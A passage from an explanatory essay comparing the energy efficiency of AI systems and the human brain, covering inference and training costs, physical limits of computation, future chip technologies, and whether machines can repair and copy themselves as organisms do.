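Chung and colleagues measured energy use per reply as well as per token. An ordinary chat reply used an average of 184 joules across the models they tested, while a reply to a problem-solving question, for which the model first wrote out long chains of reasoning, used 4,625 joules. The reasoning replies contained about ten times as many tokens, and each token also used more energy.

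Tokens in a long reply take more energy because a language model keeps a growing record of all the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, and reads it again for each new one. Unlike the weights, this record belongs to a single request, so the energy used to read it can't be shared across a batch. The record also takes up memory, leaving less for other requests. A B200 could fit only 128 requests into a batch when Qwen 3 32B was reasoning, compared with 512 in conversation.

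OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. He published this figure in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). An older, widely repeated estimate is about nine times higher, at 3 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* explains that this estimate assumed longer replies, less efficient chips and a larger model than Epoch thinks realistic.

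The table below shows how long these amounts of energy would power a brain at 20 watts or a whole body at 100 watts. The row for an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, is an illustration explained below the table.

| Machine task | Energy | Time for a 20 W brain | Time for a 100 W body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, measured average | 184 J | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| ChatGPT query, Altman's figure | 1,224 J | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
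| Reasoning reply, measured average | 4,625 J | 4 minutes | 46 seconds |
| ChatGPT query, older estimate | 10,800 J | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Agent making 100 requests, illustration | 88,000 J | 74 minutes | 15 minutes |

When a person solves a problem in less than four minutes, their brain uses less energy than an AI system uses for an average reasoning reply. A person who needs an hour uses about sixteen times as much energy as the AI system. Including the energy used by the rest of the data centre raises the break-even time to between five and a half and eight minutes.

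Agents use more energy because they keep sending the model long records of what they have done. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, cite a rise in typical prompt length from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. They calculate that this makes each request use 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. If the server saves and reuses its work on the unchanged part of the record, the figure falls to 4.8 times. Most of the remaining energy is used to read the KV cache.

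For the illustration in the table, I multiplied the energy of an average chat reply by 4.8 and assumed that the agent makes 100 requests. Without the saved work, the same run would use about 240,000 joules, enough to run a brain for more than three hours. This is only a rough estimate, because real agents may make far fewer or far more requests and the ratio comes from different models and chips. An agent making 100 requests would still use less energy than the brain of the person it replaced if the job took that person a day, but more if it took ten minutes.

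Energy use also depends on the medium. Chung and colleagues found that generating one short video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules. The higher figure, for a clip of 129 frames, is enough energy to power a human brain for 16 hours. An animator drawing the frames by hand in that time would have about seven and a half minutes for each.

None of these figures account for the quality of the work. If a model solves only half of its problems, the energy per correct answer is twice the energy per answer, and someone has to check which answers are wrong. Five minutes of checking uses 6,000 joules of brain energy, more than the model uses for an average reasoning reply. Letting the model reason for longer can improve its accuracy, but Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues find that beyond some point energy use rises faster than accuracy. In their tests, accuracy per joule was highest with a moderate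 amount of reasoning and fell by up to a factor of three when they allowed much less or much more.

### Energy per learner

So far we have compared a trained model with an educated adult, without asking what it took to produce either of them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the cost of human learning from the energy used by the whole body, about 100 watts, on the grounds that all of it may help to gather information. Over 25 years this comes to:

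100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

He finds that this is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That much energy would cover the first 25 years of 59 people's lives.

Estimates for newer models are less certain because companies often keep the necessary details secret, as Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* notes about GPT-4. If training a leading model takes 50 gigawatt-hours, as much as a 23-megawatt computing cluster would use in three months, it uses the energy of about 2,300 human upbringings. A cluster that drew 300 megawatts for three months would use about 650 gigawatt-hours, or the energy of nearly 30,000 upbringings.

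By this measure people are far more efficient learners, partly because they need much less data. But the comparison counts the machine as one learner, although one trained model can do the work of many people. If a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train gave a billion replies a day for a year, training would add 0.14 watt-hours to each reply, less than half of Altman's figure for answering a query. At 650 gigawatt-hours, it would add about 1.8 watt-hours, about five times his figure. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the training run and how much the model is used.

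We can avoid guessing these numbers by using estimates for the whole industry. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that inference accounted for 60 to 70% of the electricity AI used in 2024. If we attributed all the remaining electricity to replies, the energy per reply would rise by 43 to 67%. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite an inference share of up to 90% over a model's lifetime, and at 90% the increase would be about 11%. Either increase is far too small to cancel Qwen's twentyfold advantage over a speaker in energy per word.

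Including the energy used to raise a person makes much more difference to the human side. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Spreading the 22 megawatt-hours over those hours adds about 270 watts to the power used during work, more than thirteen times what the brain uses.

### What belongs in the human's bill

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during a visit for the India AI Impact Summit, Altman compared AI's energy use with the energy needed to raise a person. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that Anant Goenka of The Indian Express Group had asked him about ChatGPT's energy use. Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which he said requires about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He added that producing a modern person had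 taken the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

In the longer quotation given in TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'*, he objected to people comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He thought it fairer to compare the person with a model that has already been trained, and said that on that basis AI had "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency.

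He is probably right for many questions. The energy he gives for one query would power a human brain for one minute, so the machine uses less energy whenever a person would take longer than that to answer. His claim is weaker for models that reason at length about problems people find easy, and for models that serve one user at a time.

The point about evolution adds much less, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so depend on the same ancestors and accumulated knowledge. If we count this history as part of a person's energy use, we should count it as part of the machine's as well.

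Many replies had little to do with Altman's arithmetic. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. The Poke's *Uber tech bro Sam Altman said humans consumed so much more energy* (2026) collected angrier responses from X. One user wrote that living and experiencing the world is the whole point of existence, not an inefficiency. Another accused Altman of treating people as "inefficient meat computers" that need years of feeding before they become useful.

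These are moral objections, but they also suggest a practical one. People don't eat for 20 years in order to answer questions, and they don't stop eating when a machine answers instead. The energy used in a childhood is not an input to office work in the way that the energy used in a training run is an input to a chatbot. Spreading it over a career, as in the calculation above, treats everything else in a person's life as a by-product.

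The same problem arises with any broad measure of what a person uses. We could count only a worker's 20-watt brain, the whole 100-watt body, or a share of everything humanity consumes. Sharma puts the world's total energy use at about 20 trillion watts, which is nearly 2,500 watts for each person alive. An hour of work could therefore count as 20 watt-hours or nearly 2,500. The broadest measure makes almost any AI system look efficient, but most of that energy heats homes, moves vehicles and runs factories, and would still be needed if a machine took over the person's job.

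It therefore makes sense to count the brain's 20 watts or the body's 100 when comparing how efficiently people and AI systems turn energy into work. But to find out whether using AI reduces total energy use, we should count only the energy use that changes when people use AI.

The brain of someone who takes an hour to write 500 words uses 72,000 joules in that time. A busy server running Qwen 3 32B could produce the same amount of text with about 150 joules at the chip, or up to 300 for the whole data centre, which makes it hundreds of times more efficient. But the writer's brain will use the 72,000 joules during that hour anyway, so handing over the job saves energy only if the writer's equipment can be switched off. Switching off an 80-watt computer for the hour would save 288,000 joules. If the computer stays on for other work, the server's electricity is added to the total.

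## How much more efficient can machines become?

Physics would allow computers far more efficient than today's chips or the brain, but engineers may not be able to achieve all of that improvement. Conventional chips can probably become about a hundred times more efficient than they are now. This would take around fourteen years at the recent rate of improvement, and it would make them more efficient than the brain unless the higher estimates of how much the brain computes are correct.

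### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces some heat. Before the erasure a bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible microscopic states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the lost possibility by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

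Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers and discards the originals starts with 64 bits and keeps 32, so it must erase 32 bits. That takes at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A real chip uses about 20 femtojoules for the addition, or 200,000 times as much. The brain is also far from the limit, since one synaptic event uses ten million to a hundred million times the minimum needed to erase a single bit.

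Part of the excess energy is needed for reliability. A device stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries it over. The chance of this error is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. At 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is still 1 or 2%, far too high for a chip whose billions of transistors switch a billion times a second. At 1 electronvolt, more than fifty times the Landauer limit, it drops to about 2 in 10¹⁷.

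Faster switching takes more energy too. The limit assumes that the device changes state extremely slowly, and pushing charge through it faster produces more heat. Transistors also need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage.

Chips also use energy to move data through wires. To send a changed bit, a chip has to charge or discharge the whole wire, so the energy needed grows with the wire's length. Typical chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules to move a bit one millimetre, roughly three million to thirty million times the Landauer limit.

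### Is the brain already near a practical limit?

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) put the gap at about a factor of ten for a computer of the brain's size. If Cannell is right, a machine that matches the brain's efficiency will have made most of the efficiency gains possible with ordinary hardware.

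He starts from the energy that a reliable bit needs, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal loses the full energy of the bit at each tile. In this model, sending a reliable signal takes about 100 femtojoules per millimetre, or 10 if the signal is weaker and errors are corrected. Real chips use about the same amount of energy, which he takes as support for the model.

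Cannell applies the same rule to the brain. His figures imply about a billion metres of nerve fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying ten bits a second:

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules ≈ 1 watt

Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analog multiplication in which an amount of charge represents a number. That amount varies randomly, so a precise result needs many charged particles, around 100,000 for 8 bits of precision. At the brain's low voltage, all the synapses together would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt. The minimum for wiring and synapses is therefore very roughly 1 watt, and Cannell puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts.

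He also explains that the brain is slow because running faster takes more power and produces more heat. A machine with the brain's design and efficiency would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster, which would make it hotter than the surface of the sun.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputed the step about reliability. A high energy barrier protects a bit, but a device that erases the bit can in principle recover all of the barrier's energy except the Landauer minimum. Cannell replied that conventional chips and brains lose all of that energy as heat, and that he had never meant to include machines that recover it. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

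A machine can also multiply digitally instead of in analog. DaemonicSigil calculated that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Cannell objected that the lower figure ignores the energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires inside a multiplier.

Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it a given distance. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes attributed the energy that wires use to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly half a million times the energy the signal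 requires.

Engineers could avoid this loss with billions of tiny voltage converters, or with switches that respond to about a millivolt. One candidate switch is a mechanical contact that carries many electric charges, so that even a low voltage can move it. Byrnes thinks several such devices are physically sound but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. He also rejects the picture of a wire as a row of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next, because in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once.

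A commenter called spxtr offered a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable that by their calculation loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Cannell answered that such cables are far too thick to use inside a chip.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran a prize contest on the dispute and announced the result in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, and Cannell contributed some of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel described his own judgement as a layman's. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

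The critics seem to be right that Cannell found a limit on familiar kinds of hardware, not a law of nature. But the dispute matters less to Kurzweil's forecast than it might seem, because machines could still catch up with the brain even if a limit close to its efficiency stopped them from going far beyond it. Cannell himself wrote in the discussion below DaemonicSigil's post that he expects mostly smooth progress towards a singularity in about 2048.

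### Rules for a fair comparison

Much of that argument was about which energy to count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows how easily that choice can change the answer. It measures intelligent systems in bits per joule, separately for learning about an environment and for controlling it. For a system that reuses its memory at room temperature, the Landauer limit caps learning at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat.

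That cap disappears if we don't count the energy needed to blank the machine's memory. Suppose a machine receives a blank memory and copies a million bits into it. Copying into a blank memory is reversible and erases nothing, so the machine could do it with almost no heat, given almost unlimited time. But someone had to blank the memory beforehand, and the machine can't reuse it without blanking it again. Once we include that step, the Landauer limit on heat applies again.

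Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report:

- which energy they counted, including memory, sensors, communication and cooling
- any energy that the system stored or passed on as useful work
- whether they counted idle power or only the extra power for the task
- the task, its length, the precision of the measurements and any resets
- the time taken as well as the energy
- how they estimated the amount of information

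By these rules, a chip's peak rating is a poor match for the brain's 20 watts, which include all the brain's overheads.

Even a careful measurement of efficiency may mean little by itself, because it can depend on the size of the test. In a worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Training the larger one took about 4.4 billion more joules. Because it predicts text better, it could compress a billion tokens into 450 million fewer bits, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. With ten billion tokens of test text, the same models would score 1 bit per joule. Such a score is useful for ranking systems tested in the same way, but it doesn't measure how far a system is from the physical limit.

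### How much room conventional chips have left

Nearly all current chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can become by adding the energy used in transistors to the energy used in wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

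They gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and calculated the result for many random combinations. For 16-bit numbers, the middle estimate was 290 trillion operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. They estimated that efficiency could improve by between 50 and 1,000 times. For 4-bit numbers, the middle estimate was 5,000 trillion operations per joule.

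The 16-bit limit is 8 to 80 times Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain, and about six times the efficiency a 20-watt machine would need to perform Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second. Kurzweil's 500 trillion operations per joule is above the 16-bit limit but below the 4-bit limit, and Liang's 40,000 trillion is above both. The claim that conventional chips will always be less efficient than the brain therefore depends on one of the higher operation counts. The model leaves out separate memory chips, so complete computers will be less efficient than these limits.

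### How long would a gap last?

In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI gives the same rate in *AI energy use* and adds that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports a similar trend in the rated efficiency of data-centre chips. The energy needed for a trillion 16-bit operations fell from 14.14 joules in 2016 to 0.44 in 2024, or by about 31% a year. At the lowest precision each chip supports, it fell by about 42% a year.

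Rated efficiency can differ from efficiency on real work. *CEO-DC* (2025) uses measured training runs from the MLPerf benchmark and finds that efficiency doubled every 23 months on average. The doubling time ranged from 10 months for adapting a Llama 2 language model to 69 months for training ResNet, an older image model. Supercomputers have improved more slowly. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the efficiency record rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, with little progress in the latest rankings.

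The table shows how long each trend would take to close a gap of a given size.

| Trend | Doubling time | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, lowest precision | 15 months | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| AI chips, 16-bit | 22 months | 6 years | 12 years | 19 years |
| MLPerf training runs | 23 months | 6 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI | 25 months | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |
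| Supercomputers | 31 months | 9 years | 17 years | 26 years |

At Epoch's rate, chips would close a tenfold gap in about 2033, a hundredfold gap in 2040 and a thousandfold gap in 2047. Sharma estimates the present gap at 30 to 3,000 times, so it would close between about 2037 and 2050. Kurzweil's date falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the energy figures alone whether machines will catch up in time.

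The longer projections also assume that chips won't reach a limit first. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Ho and colleagues' middle estimate of the limit is nearly 130 times higher. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that estimate in about fourteen years. That improvement would close a hundredfold gap but not a thousandfold one, unless engineers also use less precise numbers or replace CMOS.

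Operations per joule don't capture all the progress, because better models need less computation for the same answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the accuracy per joule of small models on personal-computer chips rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better chips contributed a factor of 5.9 and better models a factor of about 3. Sixteen months is too short a period to extrapolate to 2045, but the result suggests that energy per task can fall much faster than energy per operation.

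### Lower precision and closer memory

Using fewer bits for each number makes multiplication circuits smaller and reduces the data that a chip has to move. Sharma finds that halving the number of bits makes a chip two to four times as efficient. With 8 bits, the B200 has a peak rating of about 20 trillion operations per joule, half its 4-bit rating. The chip's peak ratings are the manufacturer's figures for ideal conditions, in which the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

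Numerical precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, which would improve efficiency by a factor of 4 to 16 if models still worked well. Reducing precision is harder for training than for inference, and Cannell cites research suggesting that a network needs about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. There are already signs of a slowdown. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's R200, from 2026, is rated for fewer 4-bit operations per joule than the B200, because its power consumption roughly doubled. Its practical advantage comes from moving data through memory almost three times as fast.

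The larger savings may come from reducing data movement. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip simulating a brain-sized network would use almost 3,000 joules just to read all the connection strengths once from memory 3 centimetres away. Reading them a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain leaves the connection strengths in place and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer values.

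IBM's NorthPole chip copies this arrangement by spreading all its memory among its processing cores. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. The test used ResNet-50, a network small enough to fit on the chip. NorthPole's cores together hold only about 200 megabytes, so a language model with 32 billion weights would need around 80 such chips even at 4 bits per weight.

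The obstacle is the kind of memory that fits beside fast circuits. Olin-Ammentorp explains that it uses six transistors per bit and recent manufacturing advances have not made it smaller. Even the Cerebras CS-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, may need external memory for large models. Stacking memory on processors would help, but heat from the lower layers is hard to remove.

### Neuromorphic chips

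Neuromorphic chips also keep memory close to computation, and many save energy by working only when something changes. In Intel's Loihi 2, artificial neurons exchange spikes, and a circuit does nothing until a spike reaches it, so most of the chip is idle when few neurons are active.

Intel's largest machine of this type, Hala Point, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and uses up to 2,600 watts. In 2024 Intel reported up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on neural networks with few connections and little activity. That is slightly below the B200's peak rating for 8-bit numbers, but Hala Point doesn't need to batch requests to reach its figure, which could be an advantage in a robot.

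Large language models don't suit neuromorphic chips, because they multiply nearly all their weights for every token. Zador and colleagues argue that researchers need to design models for sparse signals from the start, instead of deleting connections from models built for graphics chips. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?* (2026), expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics chips, not replace them. One good use for neuromorphic hardware is the event camera, in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness, saving power and avoiding blur.

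The long-term goal of Zador and colleagues is a machine that matches the performance of today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt, within ten to twenty years. For a cluster that draws 23 megawatts, that requires a more than 23,000-fold improvement in efficiency. An improvement of that size would take about thirty years at 40% a year, so their goal requires much faster progress than chips have made so far.

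### Light, noise and reversible logic

Photonic computers use light instead of electric current. A device can multiply by dimming a beam in proportion to a number, and light can cross a chip without charging a wire. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran image, language and game-playing networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, roughly a third of the B200's efficiency.

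The wavelength of light is about a thousand times larger than the smallest electronic features Cannell considers, so optical parts take up a lot of space. Converting signals between light and electronics also uses energy. Byrnes, who disagrees with Cannell on many other points, agrees that optical links are unlikely to replace most of the short wires inside chips. Optical links are more promising over longer distances.

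Thermodynamic computing uses the thermal noise that other chips have to suppress. Its circuits flip randomly between 0 and 1, and the machine controls how likely each outcome is. This suits programs that need random samples, such as some image generators. Extropic, a company developing such hardware, calculated in 2025 that its device could use about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip on a simple image-generation test. The estimate is for tiny images and comes from a model of a future device, not measurements of a complete computer. Most AI software would need new algorithms to benefit.

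Reversible computers keep enough information to run each step backwards. Because they don't erase information, the Landauer limit doesn't apply to their logical steps. Their circuits return electric charge to the power supply instead of turning the energy into heat. The circuits have to switch slowly to lose little energy, so a useful machine would need many more of them working in parallel. It would also need room to store intermediate results that an ordinary chip throws away.

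Reversible computing could in theory improve efficiency more than any of the other routes, but it probably has the least evidence behind it. Published demonstrations have used small circuits, not competitive AI systems. Cannell described the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Ho and colleagues nevertheless mention adiabatic computing, which recovers energy through slow switching, as one way past the limits of CMOS.

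### Kurzweil's successors to the flat chip

Kurzweil relied on two of these ideas in 2005. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes, to take over as flat silicon chips reached their limits. He also argued that reversible computing could eliminate most of the energy use and heat that would otherwise restrict very powerful machines.

Neither has happened on the scale he imagined. Flat silicon processors still do most of the world's AI computing, years after he expected the change. Engineers do stack memory chips, which is a modest step into three dimensions, but Zador and colleagues list 3D chips that combine sensors, memory and processing as a goal for five to ten years from now. Heat is a large part of the problem. Doubling a chip's length, width and height gives it eight times the volume to produce heat but only four times the surface to release it.

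These failures haven't yet broken his larger trend, because flat silicon chips lasted longer than he expected and designers found savings elsewhere, particularly in lower-precision arithmetic. Energy use is also still far above the point where the Landauer limit would force a move to reversible machines. If Ho and colleagues' middle estimate is right and efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, conventional chips will reach their efficiency limit in about 2040. Kurzweil's next paradigm would then be needed about twenty years later than he predicted, but still before 2045.

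## Can machines repair, rebuild and copy themselves as organisms do?

A weed can grow from a seed, heal its wounds and produce offspring, but no machine can do all three. Engineers have reproduced some of these abilities separately, and nobody has found a physical law that forbids combining them. In a thorough comparison from 2024, robots ran much worse than animals, even though most of the robots' parts were as good or better. But intelligence doesn't seem to depend on these bodily abilities, since computers have become far more capable without them.

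### Denton's argument

Michael Denton contributed a chapter to *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book in which several critics challenged Kurzweil and he replied. Denton argued that organisms copy themselves, change their form, regenerate lost parts and assemble themselves, and that machines do none of these things. A gut bacterium can divide in about twenty minutes, many flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece, and every animal that hatches from an egg has built itself.

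Denton thinks organisms can repair, rebuild and copy themselves because their parts shape one another. He takes the idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who compared organisms with watches in 1790. One wheel in a watch moves the next, but no wheel makes another, and the watch can't replace a missing one. A tree's leaves, by contrast, feed the trunk and roots that produced them.

*The Organism as a System*, an account of the biologist Paul Weiss's work, quotes his view that in a living system the whole determines what the parts do, while in a machine the parts determine the outcome. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argues in *Organisms* (2013) that a machine serves the ends of its maker or user, whereas an organism works to keep itself going.

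Denton's argument against thinking machines then takes three steps:

1. Organisms have these abilities, and no machine has them.
2. The abilities depend on a kind of whole whose parts form one another, which nobody can put together from separately made parts.
3. Intelligence is another ability of organisms, so it may depend on the same kind of whole.

The first step was true in 2002 and is still largely true, but it can't show by itself that the barrier is permanent, so the argument depends on the second step. The third step is weaker, because an animal can have two abilities that are largely unrelated.

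### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepted much of Denton's description of existing machines. But he replied that holism, the dependence of parts on the whole, is a matter of degree, and that engineers can use the same principles as biology. His examples included software that evolves, computer viruses that copy themselves and future nanorobots, which would be about the size of a cell or smaller.

Evolved software is the best of these examples because it has produced useful designs. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random designs and scores each one on a task. It discards the worst and replaces them with altered copies of the best, then repeats the process many times. Nobody chooses the individual parts, and a part is kept only if it works well with the others. Computer viruses are a weaker example because they copy only their own code and need a computer that someone has built.

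William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design who had also written a chapter of the book, answered Kurzweil in July 2002 in *The Primacy of the First Person*. He objected that genetic algorithms succeed only when people carefully choose how to score the designs. He added that he had not seen such algorithms produce complex devices that need all their parts in place to work at all.

He was right that people usually set the goal. Some later algorithms reward designs for being new rather than for doing a particular job, but a programmer still has to define what counts as new. Denton's second step still fails, because the process can produce a design whose parts depend closely on one another, whoever sets the goal.

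Neural networks are another example. Training adjusts each weight according to the error of the whole network, which depends on all the other weights. The weights therefore shape one another's values, which is part of what Kant had in mind. But the weights don't build the chips that store them, and in that respect an AI system is still like a watch.

### Protein folding after 2002

We can test how well Denton's argument has aged by looking at his own example of holism, protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it works only after it has folded into the right shape. Each part of the chain attracts or repels other parts, including some far from it along the chain. In 2002 nobody could reliably predict the final shape from the sequence of amino acids.

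A protein chain has too many possible shapes to test every one. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible shapes. Real proteins don't try them all, and many fold in a fraction of a second.

The AI company DeepMind largely solved the prediction problem with AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted many structures to within about the width of an atom. DeepMind trained it on proteins whose shapes researchers had already measured. It also compared related proteins from many species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution are often close together in the folded protein.

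AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, not the movements that lead to it. Researchers have made less progress on simulating those movements. In 2011, Anton, a supercomputer built for such simulations, simulated the folding of twelve small proteins. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly, which makes them much harder to simulate.

Researchers can also design new proteins. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. His institute later designed proteins that assemble themselves into tiny cages. A COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022 uses one of these designs.

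The difficulty Denton identified was therefore real but not permanent. The designed cages assemble themselves, but living cells still make their protein chains, and the cages are far from being machines that can build other machines.

Kurzweil's prediction about nanorobots has held up less well. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, he recommended them as a way to connect brains to computers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected them in the 2020s, but his 2024 book puts them in the 2030s. Nobody has built a nanorobot that can travel through the brain and exchange signals with its neurons, let alone one that can copy itself. Nanorobots were among the machines he expected to share biology's methods, so much of his reply to Denton is still a prediction.

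### How a machine could copy itself

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. The apparent problem is that a machine needs a complete description of itself to build a copy. If that description is part of the machine, it seems that it must also include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

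- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes
- a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of itself

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The result is a complete copy that can copy itself in the same way. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, but von Neumann worked out his scheme before biologists understood this.

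Von Neumann later designed a detailed self-copying machine in an imaginary world, a grid of squares that each change state according to their neighbours. The design was published in 1966, after his death. It shows that a machine can in principle copy itself if it has a constant supply of suitable parts, but not how to make those parts from ore and sand, which is most of what a real factory would have to do.

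### Why factories still need people

Some factories already make machines like the ones inside them. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. But the metal, chips and many other supplies come from elsewhere, and people look after the machines.

To copy itself without people, a factory would have to make every part it needs and do all the mining, assembly, inspection and repair. A 1980 NASA study proposed a self-copying factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon and estimated that it could make 90 to 96% of its own parts by weight. The rest, such as computer chips, would come from Earth.

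The small share of parts that the factories can't make themselves matters more as they multiply. Each new 100-tonne factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of imported parts. Starting from one factory, ten doublings would add 1,023 more, which would need about 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes in total. If the supply of imported parts grew more slowly than the number of factories, it would soon limit how fast they could multiply.

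Cells have an easier job because they make almost everything from a small set of ingredients. One type of molecular machine, the ribosome, can make all of a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. Random motion brings the molecules together, and many stick only where they fit. Industry makes steel, lubricants, magnets and chips by very different processes, and then a person or robot has to put the pieces together.

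The biggest gap between machines and organisms is probably in the last few per cent of the parts a machine would need to make to copy itself, such as computer chips. A chip factory depends on extremely pure materials and on machines that take hundreds of other companies to make. Automating the final assembly of a robot doesn't supply those materials or machines.

Organisms are not fully independent either. People must eat other living things to get some amino acids and vitamins. The nearest machine equivalent to an organism may therefore be the whole industrial economy, which rebuilds and enlarges itself, but only with human labour.

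Small printers show the same limits. The RepRap, the best-known printer designed to copy itself, printed many of its plastic parts, but its owners had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together themselves. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin discuss von Neumann's idea and write that some printers now print and assemble almost all of their own parts, which overstates what the RepRap could do.

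### Why animals outran robots

Running is a good test of Denton's claim about parts and wholes because robots and animals both run but are made of different parts. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) concluded that animals were ahead of robots in range, agility and robustness (maintaining performance when the runner or the ground changes).

Comparing the parts gave a very different result. The researchers divided runners into five subsystems and looked for measures that apply to both animals and machines. The table gives their main results, mostly for robots and animals heavier than a kilogram.

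| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where machines lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat yields more than twice as much energy per kilogram as an engine's fuel and 50 times as much as a battery | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a fuel tank fills at least ten times as fast as an animal can digest food |
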